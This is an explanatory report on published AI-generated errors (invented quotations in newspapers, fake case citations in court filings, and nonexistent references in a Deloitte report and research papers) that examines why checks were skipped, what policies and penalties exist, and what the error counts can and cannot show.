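Searching the blog post for each quotation would have taken seconds, but Edwards had COVID, with a high fever, and was rushing to finish. Edwards wrote in a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story about AI being mean gets pulled because journalist used AI* that his co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted him to provide accurate quotations. An editor can't tell just by reading a plausible quotation whether it came from a blog post or a chatbot.

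Ars Technica withdrew the article and then fired Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed. It also rewrote its rule so that staff may no longer use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

The new rule would have prevented the error if Edwards had followed it, and it is clearer than the old one about what a reporter may do with his notes. But an editor still can't see whether reporters comply. The rule also seems to exclude some fairly safe methods, such as having a model locate passages in a long transcript for the reporter to copy from the original. A newsroom could instead require reporters to give the editor a link or a time in the recording for every quotation. The editor could then spot-check the quotations, and would also catch misquotations that reporters make themselves.

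In July 2025, Audrey Korte, a reporter at the Wisconsin State Journal, used Microsoft's Copilot to help with a story about plans to redevelop a site in downtown Madison. The story ran on the front page on a Sunday with invented quotations and false details of the plans. The newspaper took it down later that day, citing "unauthorized" use of AI. It also published a newly reported version and fired Korte. It isn't clear that Korte knew the newspaper had a rule about using AI.

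But the newspaper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed Copilot on Korte's work computer. In *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, Shreiner reports that Korte later said she had received no training and no written AI policy. An editor who compared the story with the development plans could have found the false details. Presumably nobody did because editors tend to trust a staff reporter's account of documents she has read.

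Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Shreiner it was fair to say that journalists should know certain basics whatever the rules on AI, but he thought it too easy to blame only Korte when she worked without guidelines or training. Judith Davidoff, whose newspaper Isthmus broke the story, called the incident an organizational failure in The Daily Cardinal's *Madison media organizations weigh ethical AI usage in journalism* (2025). If Korte's account is right, a clear written rule might have prevented this error. The rule would have had to name tasks as well as tools, since an employee can reasonably assume she may use software her employer has installed.

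The Danish newspaper Berlingske had written rules on AI when it published invented experts and quotations in May 2026. The rules banned using AI to produce articles directly but allowed it for research and summaries. Tobitt reports that the AI tool was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but it wasn't given the article and made up the results. Opening the earlier article would have exposed the invention immediately. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Summarising is normally one of the easier tasks to check, but only if someone makes sure the generator received the source.

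The New York Times made a similar mistake but did not ban the use of AI that caused it. On 14 April 2026 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" who should resign that night. An AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation. In the speech that the Times later quoted, Poilievre proposed letting constituents petition to remove such politicians, so the false quotation misrepresented his policy as well as his tone.

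The Times's public principles require journalists to vet work that uses generative AI. In an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026), the newspaper said the reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the tool returned, but did not criticise her for using it. She was the Canada bureau chief, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The Times replaced the quotation on 1 May. As at Ars Technica, searching the original words for the quotation would have caught the error, whatever the policy on AI.

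A ban on AI can also be broken several times before anyone notices. In December 2026, the Washington Sun said it had found "a number of recent stories" that broke its prohibition on using AI to write or edit, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026). The Sun removed some of the stories and cut suspected AI-generated passages from others.

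### Text from freelancers and strangers

A newsroom has even less control over how outside contributors work. In January 2026, the New York Times published the novelist Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. Preston had used an AI tool on his draft and didn't notice that it added language from a Guardian review of the book, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026). FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) reproduces some of the matching passages. Both reviews called one character "lazy" and "Machiavellian" and described the novel as a love song, or song of love, to "a country of contradictions".

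The Times said that relying on AI and including another writer's unattributed work were serious violations of its standards. It added a note to the review and stopped working with Preston, who had written six reviews for it since 2021.

Ordinary fact-checking would probably not have caught this error, because the copied passages described the novel accurately. An editor would have had to search for matching text or compare the review with earlier ones. Stricter rules would have helped only if Preston had obeyed them. In May the Times reminded its freelancers that they may not submit anything that AI tools have generated or modified, or put their drafts into such tools. Pugliese published the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. The reminder came shortly after the Poilievre correction, although a staff journalist had made that mistake. The Times told CJR, for *Erroneous AI* (2026),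 that the two were unrelated.

Outside contributors don't always know a newsroom's rules. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles in March 2026 after their author said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing. Crikey's policy prohibited this, but its editor admitted that nobody had sent her the policy. Explaining it to her more clearly could well have prevented the breach.

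The same use of AI can also break the rules at one newspaper and be acceptable at another. In August 2026, the Financial Times put a disclaimer on an article by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed his draft. Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it expressed his genuine opinion. Tobitt lists both among AI scandals, but neither newspaper identified a factual error.

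In September 2026, *Science* magazine removed an article by someone who had impersonated the British journalist Caroline Williams and apparently used AI to write it. The editors had dealt with the impostor only by email. They found no specific factual errors, but two quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other writers. *Science* now intends to speak to new writers by phone or video, though its news editor doubted that this would be a perfect solution.

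The same month, several Canadian outlets removed articles by "Daniel Robson", an apparently invented writer who had published more than two dozen pieces. The magazine *Policy Options* had accepted one partly because his byline had appeared elsewhere. Its editor called this a "trust cascade", in which each publication becomes a credential for the next. The Sun-Times had trusted King Features in much the same way. The Ottawa Citizen now requires writers of opinion pieces to meet a staff journalist in person.

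In October, OpenAI reported that people in Iran had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented names. The publisher of one small Florida newspaper told the Washington Post that he had not verified the author because the column came from a think tank that regularly sent him material. Like the other impostors, this writer would have ignored any rule about AI. Only checking the writer's identity could have exposed the deception, since even a careful check of the text might have found nothing wrong.

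### When reporters did check

At the Sacramento Bee, the required check took place but missed an error. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent, which rewrites journalists' stories for different audiences. McClatchy tells staff that the tool doesn't add, change or invent facts. In April 2026, the Bee used it to produce a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women.

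McClatchy requires the original reporters to review such versions. CJR reported that they did so but missed the error. The Bee later removed the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently against company policy. McClatchy gives a milder account, saying that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor then thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

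These reporters knew the story, but this kind of error is easy to miss. Each detail in the sentence could be true of somebody, and a reader who recognizes them may not check whether they belong to the same woman. CJR suggests that the extra work of checking machine-written copy may also have contributed.

Keeping stories that accuse people of crimes out of the rewriting tool would have been safer than relying on the check. McClatchy could still use the tool for restaurant openings. It would lose a few alternative versions of its most sensitive stories, which seems a small loss.

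Extensive editing can also miss false quotations, because an editor can improve a sentence many times without checking who said it. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes how his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before he discovered 26 quotations that didn't hold up.

The Daily Beast had safeguards when it tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, but an error still got through, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

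### Who noticed, and how long it took

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them. The table's second-to-last column gives the time between each text's publication and its removal or correction.

| Case | Who noticed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, quotations | The engineer it misquoted | 2 days | Futurism |
| New York Times, Poilievre quotation | A reader, the next day | 17 days | Unpublished |
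| New York Times, book review | A reader | About 12 weeks | TheWrap |
| *Science*, impostor | Its staff, after the real journalist warned editors online | About 3 months | Tobitt |

Outsiders provided the first clue in all four cases. When newsrooms found the problem themselves, they sometimes did so through payment details rather than the text. *Wired* became suspicious of a freelance contributor in 2025 after an unusual request for payment, and the Mississippi Free Press exposed a fake columnist in 2026 because the name on an invoice didn't match. The Telegraph and Bristol Live each published a chatbot's remarks to its user in their articles. If the user had deleted those remarks, readers would have had much less reason for suspicion.

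Invented quotations probably feature so often because the person quoted can object. Nobody has the same reason to complain when a summary omits an important qualification. Even misquoted people may not find out. In 2024, a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, published invented quotations attributed to the state's governor. The governor's staff learned about them only when a reporter from a rival newspaper called, according to Fortune (2024).

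Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and executive at the European publisher Mediahuis, used AI to summarise reports for his blog and published some of the text from the summaries as quotations. He realised in late 2025 that two posts contained false quotations, but did not correct them at the time. The errors became public in March 2026, after the Dutch journalist Menno van den Bos investigated.

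The published cases can't provide an error rate. A list of 50 failures could come from ten thousand AI-assisted articles or from ten million, and nobody knows how many failures are missing from it. The list also can't show which cause is most common, because a newsroom that fires a reporter for breaking its rules attracts attention, while one that quietly fixes a bad summary usually doesn't. Journalists misquoted people before they had chatbots, so a fair comparison would also need the error rate for articles written without AI.

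Van den Bos came closer to measuring a rate because he also counted the posts without problems. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that he found false or unverifiable quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, or 28%. But he was investigating a writer he already suspected, so the figure is weak evidence about other writers. To estimate its own rate, a newsroom would need to audit a random sample of its articles, including ones nobody had complained about.

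## Court filings: checks that are cheap and often skipped

Nearly every court decision has a reference number and a published text, so anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. A newspaper checking a quotation may have no such public record. Lawyers also sign their filings, their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, and judges can punish lawyers who make them. Even so, courts around the world have found AI-invented material in more than 2,300 cases since 2023.

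### Mata v. Avianca, 2023

The best-known case began as a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to help oppose a motion to dismiss because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six decisions cited in their filing that did not exist, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. A search of any law library would have exposed the mistake.

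In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith and punished them for their decision to "double down" as well as for the original error.

Castel attached one of the invented decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major commercial databases of American law, initially loaded the full text of the fake case, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both now put a warning on any decision that discusses suspected fake citations.

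### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by generative AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes a few unconfirmed cases. The database leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with but didn't write about.

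Charlotin's count of AI hallucination cases was 149 in early June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). By late December it was 712, and he was adding five or six cases a day (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

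The total can only rise, so the quarterly figures show the trend better. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Some of the decline may disappear, because he keeps finding older decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so at least 232 of those were added later. Late additions on that scale would lift the third quarter above the first quarter's current figure.

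Counts of these cases vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Some concerned witness statements, which no legal database can check. In one, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence".

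Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases of fake citations, all things considered, but judges who have to deal with them are more concerned. A Texas judge, whose court is among the busiest in the United States, received a brief in which the only real case cited was one the other side had provided. She complained that the court had few resources to spare for finding fake citations.

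### Lawyers and people representing themselves

About 60% of the American cases in June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers. In Lee's British collection, 64% of the entries involved people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked more closely at the lawyers. She downloaded Charlotin's American cases on 9 October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed a duplicate and two misclassified entries. That left 114 cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. She used court orders, dockets and firms' websites to identify who filed each document and the size of their firm.

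Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The claimant's side filed the faulty document in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%.

Solo lawyers have no colleague to check a brief and may not be able to afford a full research subscription, so they plausibly make this mistake more often. But Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If these practices file most of the documents in the kinds of case she studied, they would account for most of the errors even if they were as careful as everyone else.

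### Three checks of rising cost

A lawyer can check that a cited case exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that it supports the argument. A lookup can confirm that the case exists. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that checking quotations and page references requires the text of the decision. Checking whether the case supports the argument also requires the text.

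A lookup has to confirm that a citation's reference number belongs to the named case, because a nonexistent case can be cited with a real number. In an English housing case, a barrister acting for Frederick Ayinde cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had a real reference number, but it belonged to a decision about a charity's business rates (*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, High Court, 2025).

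Looking up a case can be free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the tools of the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Its website looks up one citation at a time, and developers can use a companion service to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million.

Checking a quotation takes slightly longer, because the lawyer has to open the decision and search for the words. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. His correction only removed the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

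Somebody has to read a case to find out whether it supports the argument. A passage may describe the losing side's position, or the decision may depend on facts that the new case lacks. A later court may also have overturned the decision. Commercial services called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. A filing can also misstate a statute. Ayinde's barrister wrote that the Housing Act required a council to house someone while it reviewed a homelessness decision, but the Act says only that the council "may" do so. The Act is real, so looking it up by name would not have revealed the mistake.

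Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and quotes from ten of them. Looking up the cases takes 20 minutes at one minute each, checking the quotations takes another 20 minutes at two minutes each, and reading the cases takes ten hours at half an hour each. A lawyer who knows the field would have read some of them already. But looking up the cases finds only the crudest errors, and a lawyer who stops there may have done only 3% of the checking.

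### What the rules require

The American Bar Association published its ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The opinion also calls for lawyers to review citations and analysis before submitting them to a court.

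An article in the National Law Review calls the passage on specialist tools wrong and criticises Mississippi's bar for copying it. The ABA has a point about generating ideas, since a bad suggestion does no harm if the lawyer rejects it. Its reliance on a lawyer's experience with a tool is harder to defend, because a lawyer who has checked 50 answers and found no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. Using the tool without checking its answers teaches the lawyer very little about how often it is wrong.

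The English High Court set a stricter standard in June 2025, when it considered Ayinde's case together with another. The court said that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them professionally. Such sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research.

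Haringey Law Centre, which had hired Ayinde's barrister, did not normally verify the cases that barristers cited. In February 2025, the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find five of the cases she had cited. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times, apparently without searching for the cases itself. A month later it sent the council a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The law centre now requires its staff to check every citation.

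The High Court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask about them in future cases. It listed its powers, from costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, and said that a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported that the court did not start contempt proceedings against either of the two lawyers before it.

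The barrister denied using AI, and the judge who made the costs order could not determine whether she had. He didn't need to, because citing a case without caring whether it exists is improper wherever the citation came from. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) applies the same principle by requiring anyone who signs a court document to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can punish a false representation. The rule took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the National Law Review, and it covers people without lawyers, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026).

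Florida's court also overrode differing local orders that had required people to disclose or certify their use of AI (Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026)). Some other American courts still require labels on documents prepared with AI. A lawyer quoted in heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* objected that law firms' ordinary software now includes AI, so almost every document would need a label. Judges could not then use the labels to decide which documents to check.

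A columnist for the NY Daily Record (2026) found Florida's rule almost absurd, since lawyers obviously have to cite real cases. The rule adds little to a lawyer's duties. Its main use may be as a last reminder to check citations before signing, especially for first-time filers. But a person who trusts a chatbot can sign in good faith without looking anything up. It is also somewhat unclear whether "accurately cited" means the signer must confirm that each case supports the argument, though the rule separately requires good grounds for the document.

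### How reliable the research tools are

Commercial legal research tools usually search a collection of real cases and give the results to the model before it answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, so the figures cover much more than invented cases. They tested 2024 versions of the products, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

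In 2026, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, tested models on whole briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Harvey and Magesh's team tested different kinds of work, so their results don't show how far the error rate has fallen. But the results suggest that models can now make serious mistakes while citing only real cases. If so, a search for fake citations will catch a shrinking share of errors, and lawyers will need to spend more time on the slow check.

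Specialist products can still supply a case that doesn't exist. In January 2026, a federal court in California declined to punish a lawyer for a fake citation that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The court considered the mistake inadvertent, according to Charlotin. A lawyer who gets a citation from Westlaw's AI can check it by opening the case in Westlaw's database, but asking the AI whether the case is real would repeat the mistake in Mata.

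### Why people skip a check that takes minutes

Many lawyers blame a lack of time. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, health problems and relatives to care for, and the size of their firms suggests that many have little help. Lack of time could well explain why a lawyer doesn't read 20 decisions in full, but it is a weaker excuse for not looking them up, particularly after a warning. Ayinde's lawyers spent a month exchanging emails and calls about five cases that they could have searched for in ten minutes.

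Ignorance was a believable excuse in 2023. The programmer Simon Willison expected then that publicity about Mata would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. By 2026 that excuse was harder to believe. The lawyer who removed the quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In June, Masnick wrote in *ai hallucinations* that a court had caught lawyers for an American campaign group citing fake cases, and that their corrected brief contained more fake cases.

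Some people may not realize that they are using AI. A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to the report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Ayinde's barrister also said she might have used AI summaries of search results without recognizing them. Training people to distrust ChatGPT doesn't help much if they think they are using a search engine. A habit of opening every case before citing it works whether or not they know they are using AI.

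Misplaced trust in specialist tools accounts for some of the errors. The tool is known in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three, so most did not involve the two big legal publishers, though the other 80 cases could look different. Trust in colleagues may matter as much. Nobody at Haringey Law Centre had thought that a barrister would cite a case that did not exist, and the Chicago Sun-Times had assumed that its supplier checked its own work.

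Penalties may also have been too small to persuade lawyers to check their citations. Sanctions in the early cases were usually between $1,500 and $5,000. Suppose that looking up 20 citations costs $100 of a lawyer's time and finds every fake one. If the penalty is $5,000, checking saves the lawyer money on average only when the chance of being penalized is above 2%. In March 2026, a federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). With a penalty that large, the threshold falls to about one in 1,100. The lawyer's reputation and the client's case are also at risk, so the true threshold should be lower in both examples.

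Such large penalties are rare. Of 21 cases involving lawyers that Charlotin listed for two weeks in January 2026, only two had led to a fine or an order to pay costs, although several were still open. Many of the others ended in a warning or a referral to the bar. The largest sums often reimburse opponents for the time they spent on the faulty filing, which has the advantage of making the side that skipped the check pay for it. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations.

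Lawyers' share of the American cases hardly changed as penalties rose. It was about 42% in October 2025, using Pfefferkorn's counts, and about 40% in June 2026. If the penalties strongly deterred lawyers, we would expect their share to fall, because people without lawyers mostly receive warnings. This is weak evidence, since AI use may have grown at different speeds in the two groups. But it gives little support to the idea that fines alone will solve the problem, and lawyers who are certain that a citation is real have no reason to fear being fined for it.

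### What nobody can conclude without a total

Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, which they could be fairly sure involved AI. They also showed that such estimates are fragile, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

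Researchers used a detector called Pangram to estimate that about 18% of federal court complaints in 2026 probably contained AI text, according to AI Directory's *AI Tools Driving More Self Represented Court Cases*. They found no clear sign that courts dismissed the AI-assisted cases more often. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises this kind of estimate because detectors can wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. Even a perfect estimate for complaints would be an awkward total to use here, because a complaint mainly sets out the facts of a dispute and most case citations appear in later briefs.

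Without a reliable total, the growth of the database in 2025 can't show that the tools or their users were getting worse. If twice as many people used AI and each was half as likely to file a fake citation, the number of cases would stay the same. The number of people suing without a lawyer was also growing. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that they brought 11.33% of federal civil cases before generative AI and 16.94% afterwards. They brought 41,490 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The decline in 2026 is better evidence of improvement, since AI use was probably still growing, but judges may also have stopped writing about an error they now see often.

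Comparisons between groups have the same problem. People without lawyers make up 60% of the cases, but that doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers. They may file more AI-assisted documents, and opposing lawyers may check their citations more closely. ChatGPT may be named most often because more lawyers use it. A fall in reported cases after Florida's rule could mean that people were checking their citations, or that everyone's tools had improved.

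Science has a better measure of invented citations than the courts do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including papers that nobody had complained about, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were invented. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of such errors. A researcher could look up the citations in a random sample of briefs and compare the number of fakes with the number in a similar sample from before 2022. This would be easiest in the American federal courts, which keep their filings in one system. State courts hear the vast majority of cases, but their records are much more scattered.

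## Who answers for the text, and who is told

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations whether or not she has checked them. Courts have enforced that rule, but lawyers have kept citing invented cases, because being responsible for a text is different from checking it. Disclosure, which means telling editors, clients, courts or readers that someone used a text generator and for what, is separate from both. A publisher can label an AI-written article that nobody checked. Policies often combine responsibility, checking and disclosure under a phrase such as "human oversight", but an organization can have any one of them without the others. For example, a reporter can verify every word of an AI draft without disclosing that AI wrote it.

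In September 2026, Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk produced an article that appeared under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who said she had not known about or approved it. According to Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026), a scathing blog post by a journalism teacher, the newspaper claims that staff review and edit the desk's work. Someone may have reviewed this article, but Durbin, the person named as its author, had not. The site removed her byline and left the article up. Its editor, Chris Quinn, called the byline a simple mistake caused by a miscommunication between editors.

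### The case for a named person

Many policies are based on the argument that a named person who has to answer for a text will check it as carefully as the risk deserves, or write it herself, because she will face consequences for errors. By this argument, the organization doesn't need a list of permitted tasks, since the person who knows the work best will decide sensibly what to delegate.

The argument is attractive because a rule about responsibility covers tools that don't exist yet, and organizations can enforce it without detecting the use of AI. They already treat junior staff this way, since a partner who signs a report answers for the analyst's mistakes.

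Making someone responsible for a text makes its errors more likely to be caught only if that person can find them, has time to look, and would lose enough from a mistake to make looking worthwhile. An editor who reads no Spanish can accept full responsibility for a Spanish translation without being any better at checking it. Naming the editor still lets an injured reader or client know whom to hold to account, but that helps only after the harm is done, and some harms can't be repaired.

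### Deloitte's partial refund

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). A researcher outside the firm noticed the problems. In the corrected version, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and disclosed that it had used a language model.

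Deloitte could have checked the references, and it had a financial reason to. It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, CFO Dive reported. If looking up every reference and quotation would have cost A$5,000 and caught every fabrication, the refund alone would have justified the check as long as the chance of having to pay it was above about 5%. A consultancy's reputation is also worth far more than the refund. It seems more likely that the people in charge didn't expect to find anything, or thought a colleague had already checked, than that they weighed the risk and accepted it.

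The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had not found the errors before publication either. Emails it released show how it responded once it knew. A deputy secretary pointed out that Deloitte had cited one case three times with a reference number that belonged to an unrelated migration case, and asked the firm to check every reference. She also wanted a "personal assurance" that someone would verify the final report before the department received it, which was useful mainly because she had specified what to check.

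Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If that is true, the dozen references it removed weren't supporting the findings, and the client had paid for evidence it didn't get. Because the report concerned the welfare system, much of the harm from any wrong advice would have fallen on people who receive benefits, who would not have shared in the refund.

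A second case followed within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also cited research that did not exist. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte again stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. At the time, nobody had announced a refund.

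### Authors who answer for everything

Research publishing has some of the clearest rules on responsibility. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), bars listing a chatbot as an author because it can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality. The human authors are responsible and must describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. ICLR, an AI research conference, has separate policies on disclosure and responsibility. Authors must therefore disclose their use of AI even if all their references are correct, and disclosure doesn't excuse a false reference.

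Invented references have appeared in papers that passed peer review, even though making a named person answer for the text should work better in academic publishing than almost anywhere else. Authors can look up their own references, usually have weeks or months to do it, and risk their reputations if they don't.

Several groups have counted invented references in research papers. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, scanned papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and listed the invented references it had confirmed. At least three reviewers had assessed each of those papers, according to Fortune (2026). In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used software that looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe covered every paper from three conferences on language processing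 in *HalluCitation Matters*. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports their totals. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) combined an automated search of computing education papers with checks by hand.

| Count | Papers examined | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025 | At least one confirmed invented reference | 1.1% (51 papers) |
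| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 | At least two references that probably don't exist or have badly wrong author lists | About 5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | At least one invented reference | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference | At least one invented reference | 2.3% |

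The two figures for NeurIPS differ mostly because of method. GPTZero's is a minimum because it includes only confirmed cases. The higher figure also includes likely cases, some of which may be human errors, since people can get an author list badly wrong without AI. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most of the references its software flagged were real works with faulty details. Yin's much larger audit starts with the share of references that could not be matched to a real work before language models came into wide use. It treats that share as ordinary error and counts only the rise above it, without classifying individual references.

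In Yin's audit, papers by one author or a small team had markedly higher rates of invented references than papers by large teams. One might expect the opposite, because each author on a large team can assume that another has checked. A large team may have more people who know the literature and would notice an unfamiliar title, but large teams also tend to have more experience and money, which could explain the difference.

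The later checks caught few of these errors. Yin estimates that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, got past its moderators. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained when a journal published the paper. Reviewers judge methods and results, and most probably don't see looking up references as their job.

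Software can do much of the work of checking references. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 a paper when they scanned a whole conference. At that price, checking all 4,841 NeurIPS papers would cost less than $200, not counting the time people spend confirming what the software flags. The person responsible for a text is therefore not always the best person to check it. A conference can run one program over every paper and still hold authors responsible for false references.

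In 2026, ACL, the main conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they contained invented references. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior organizers confirmed that the works did not exist. According to the conference's statement, the same rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference. The rejected papers have to go through the normal resubmission process.

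Researchers disagree about whether that penalty is fair. In a statistics blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them, and what one bad reference proves about the rest of a paper. It proves that the authors never opened that source, which is weak evidence about their experiments. Rejecting a paper over one reference in fifty seems harsh as a judgment of the research. It is easier to defend as a deterrent, since most invented references go unnoticed and a mild penalty would give authors little reason to check their references.

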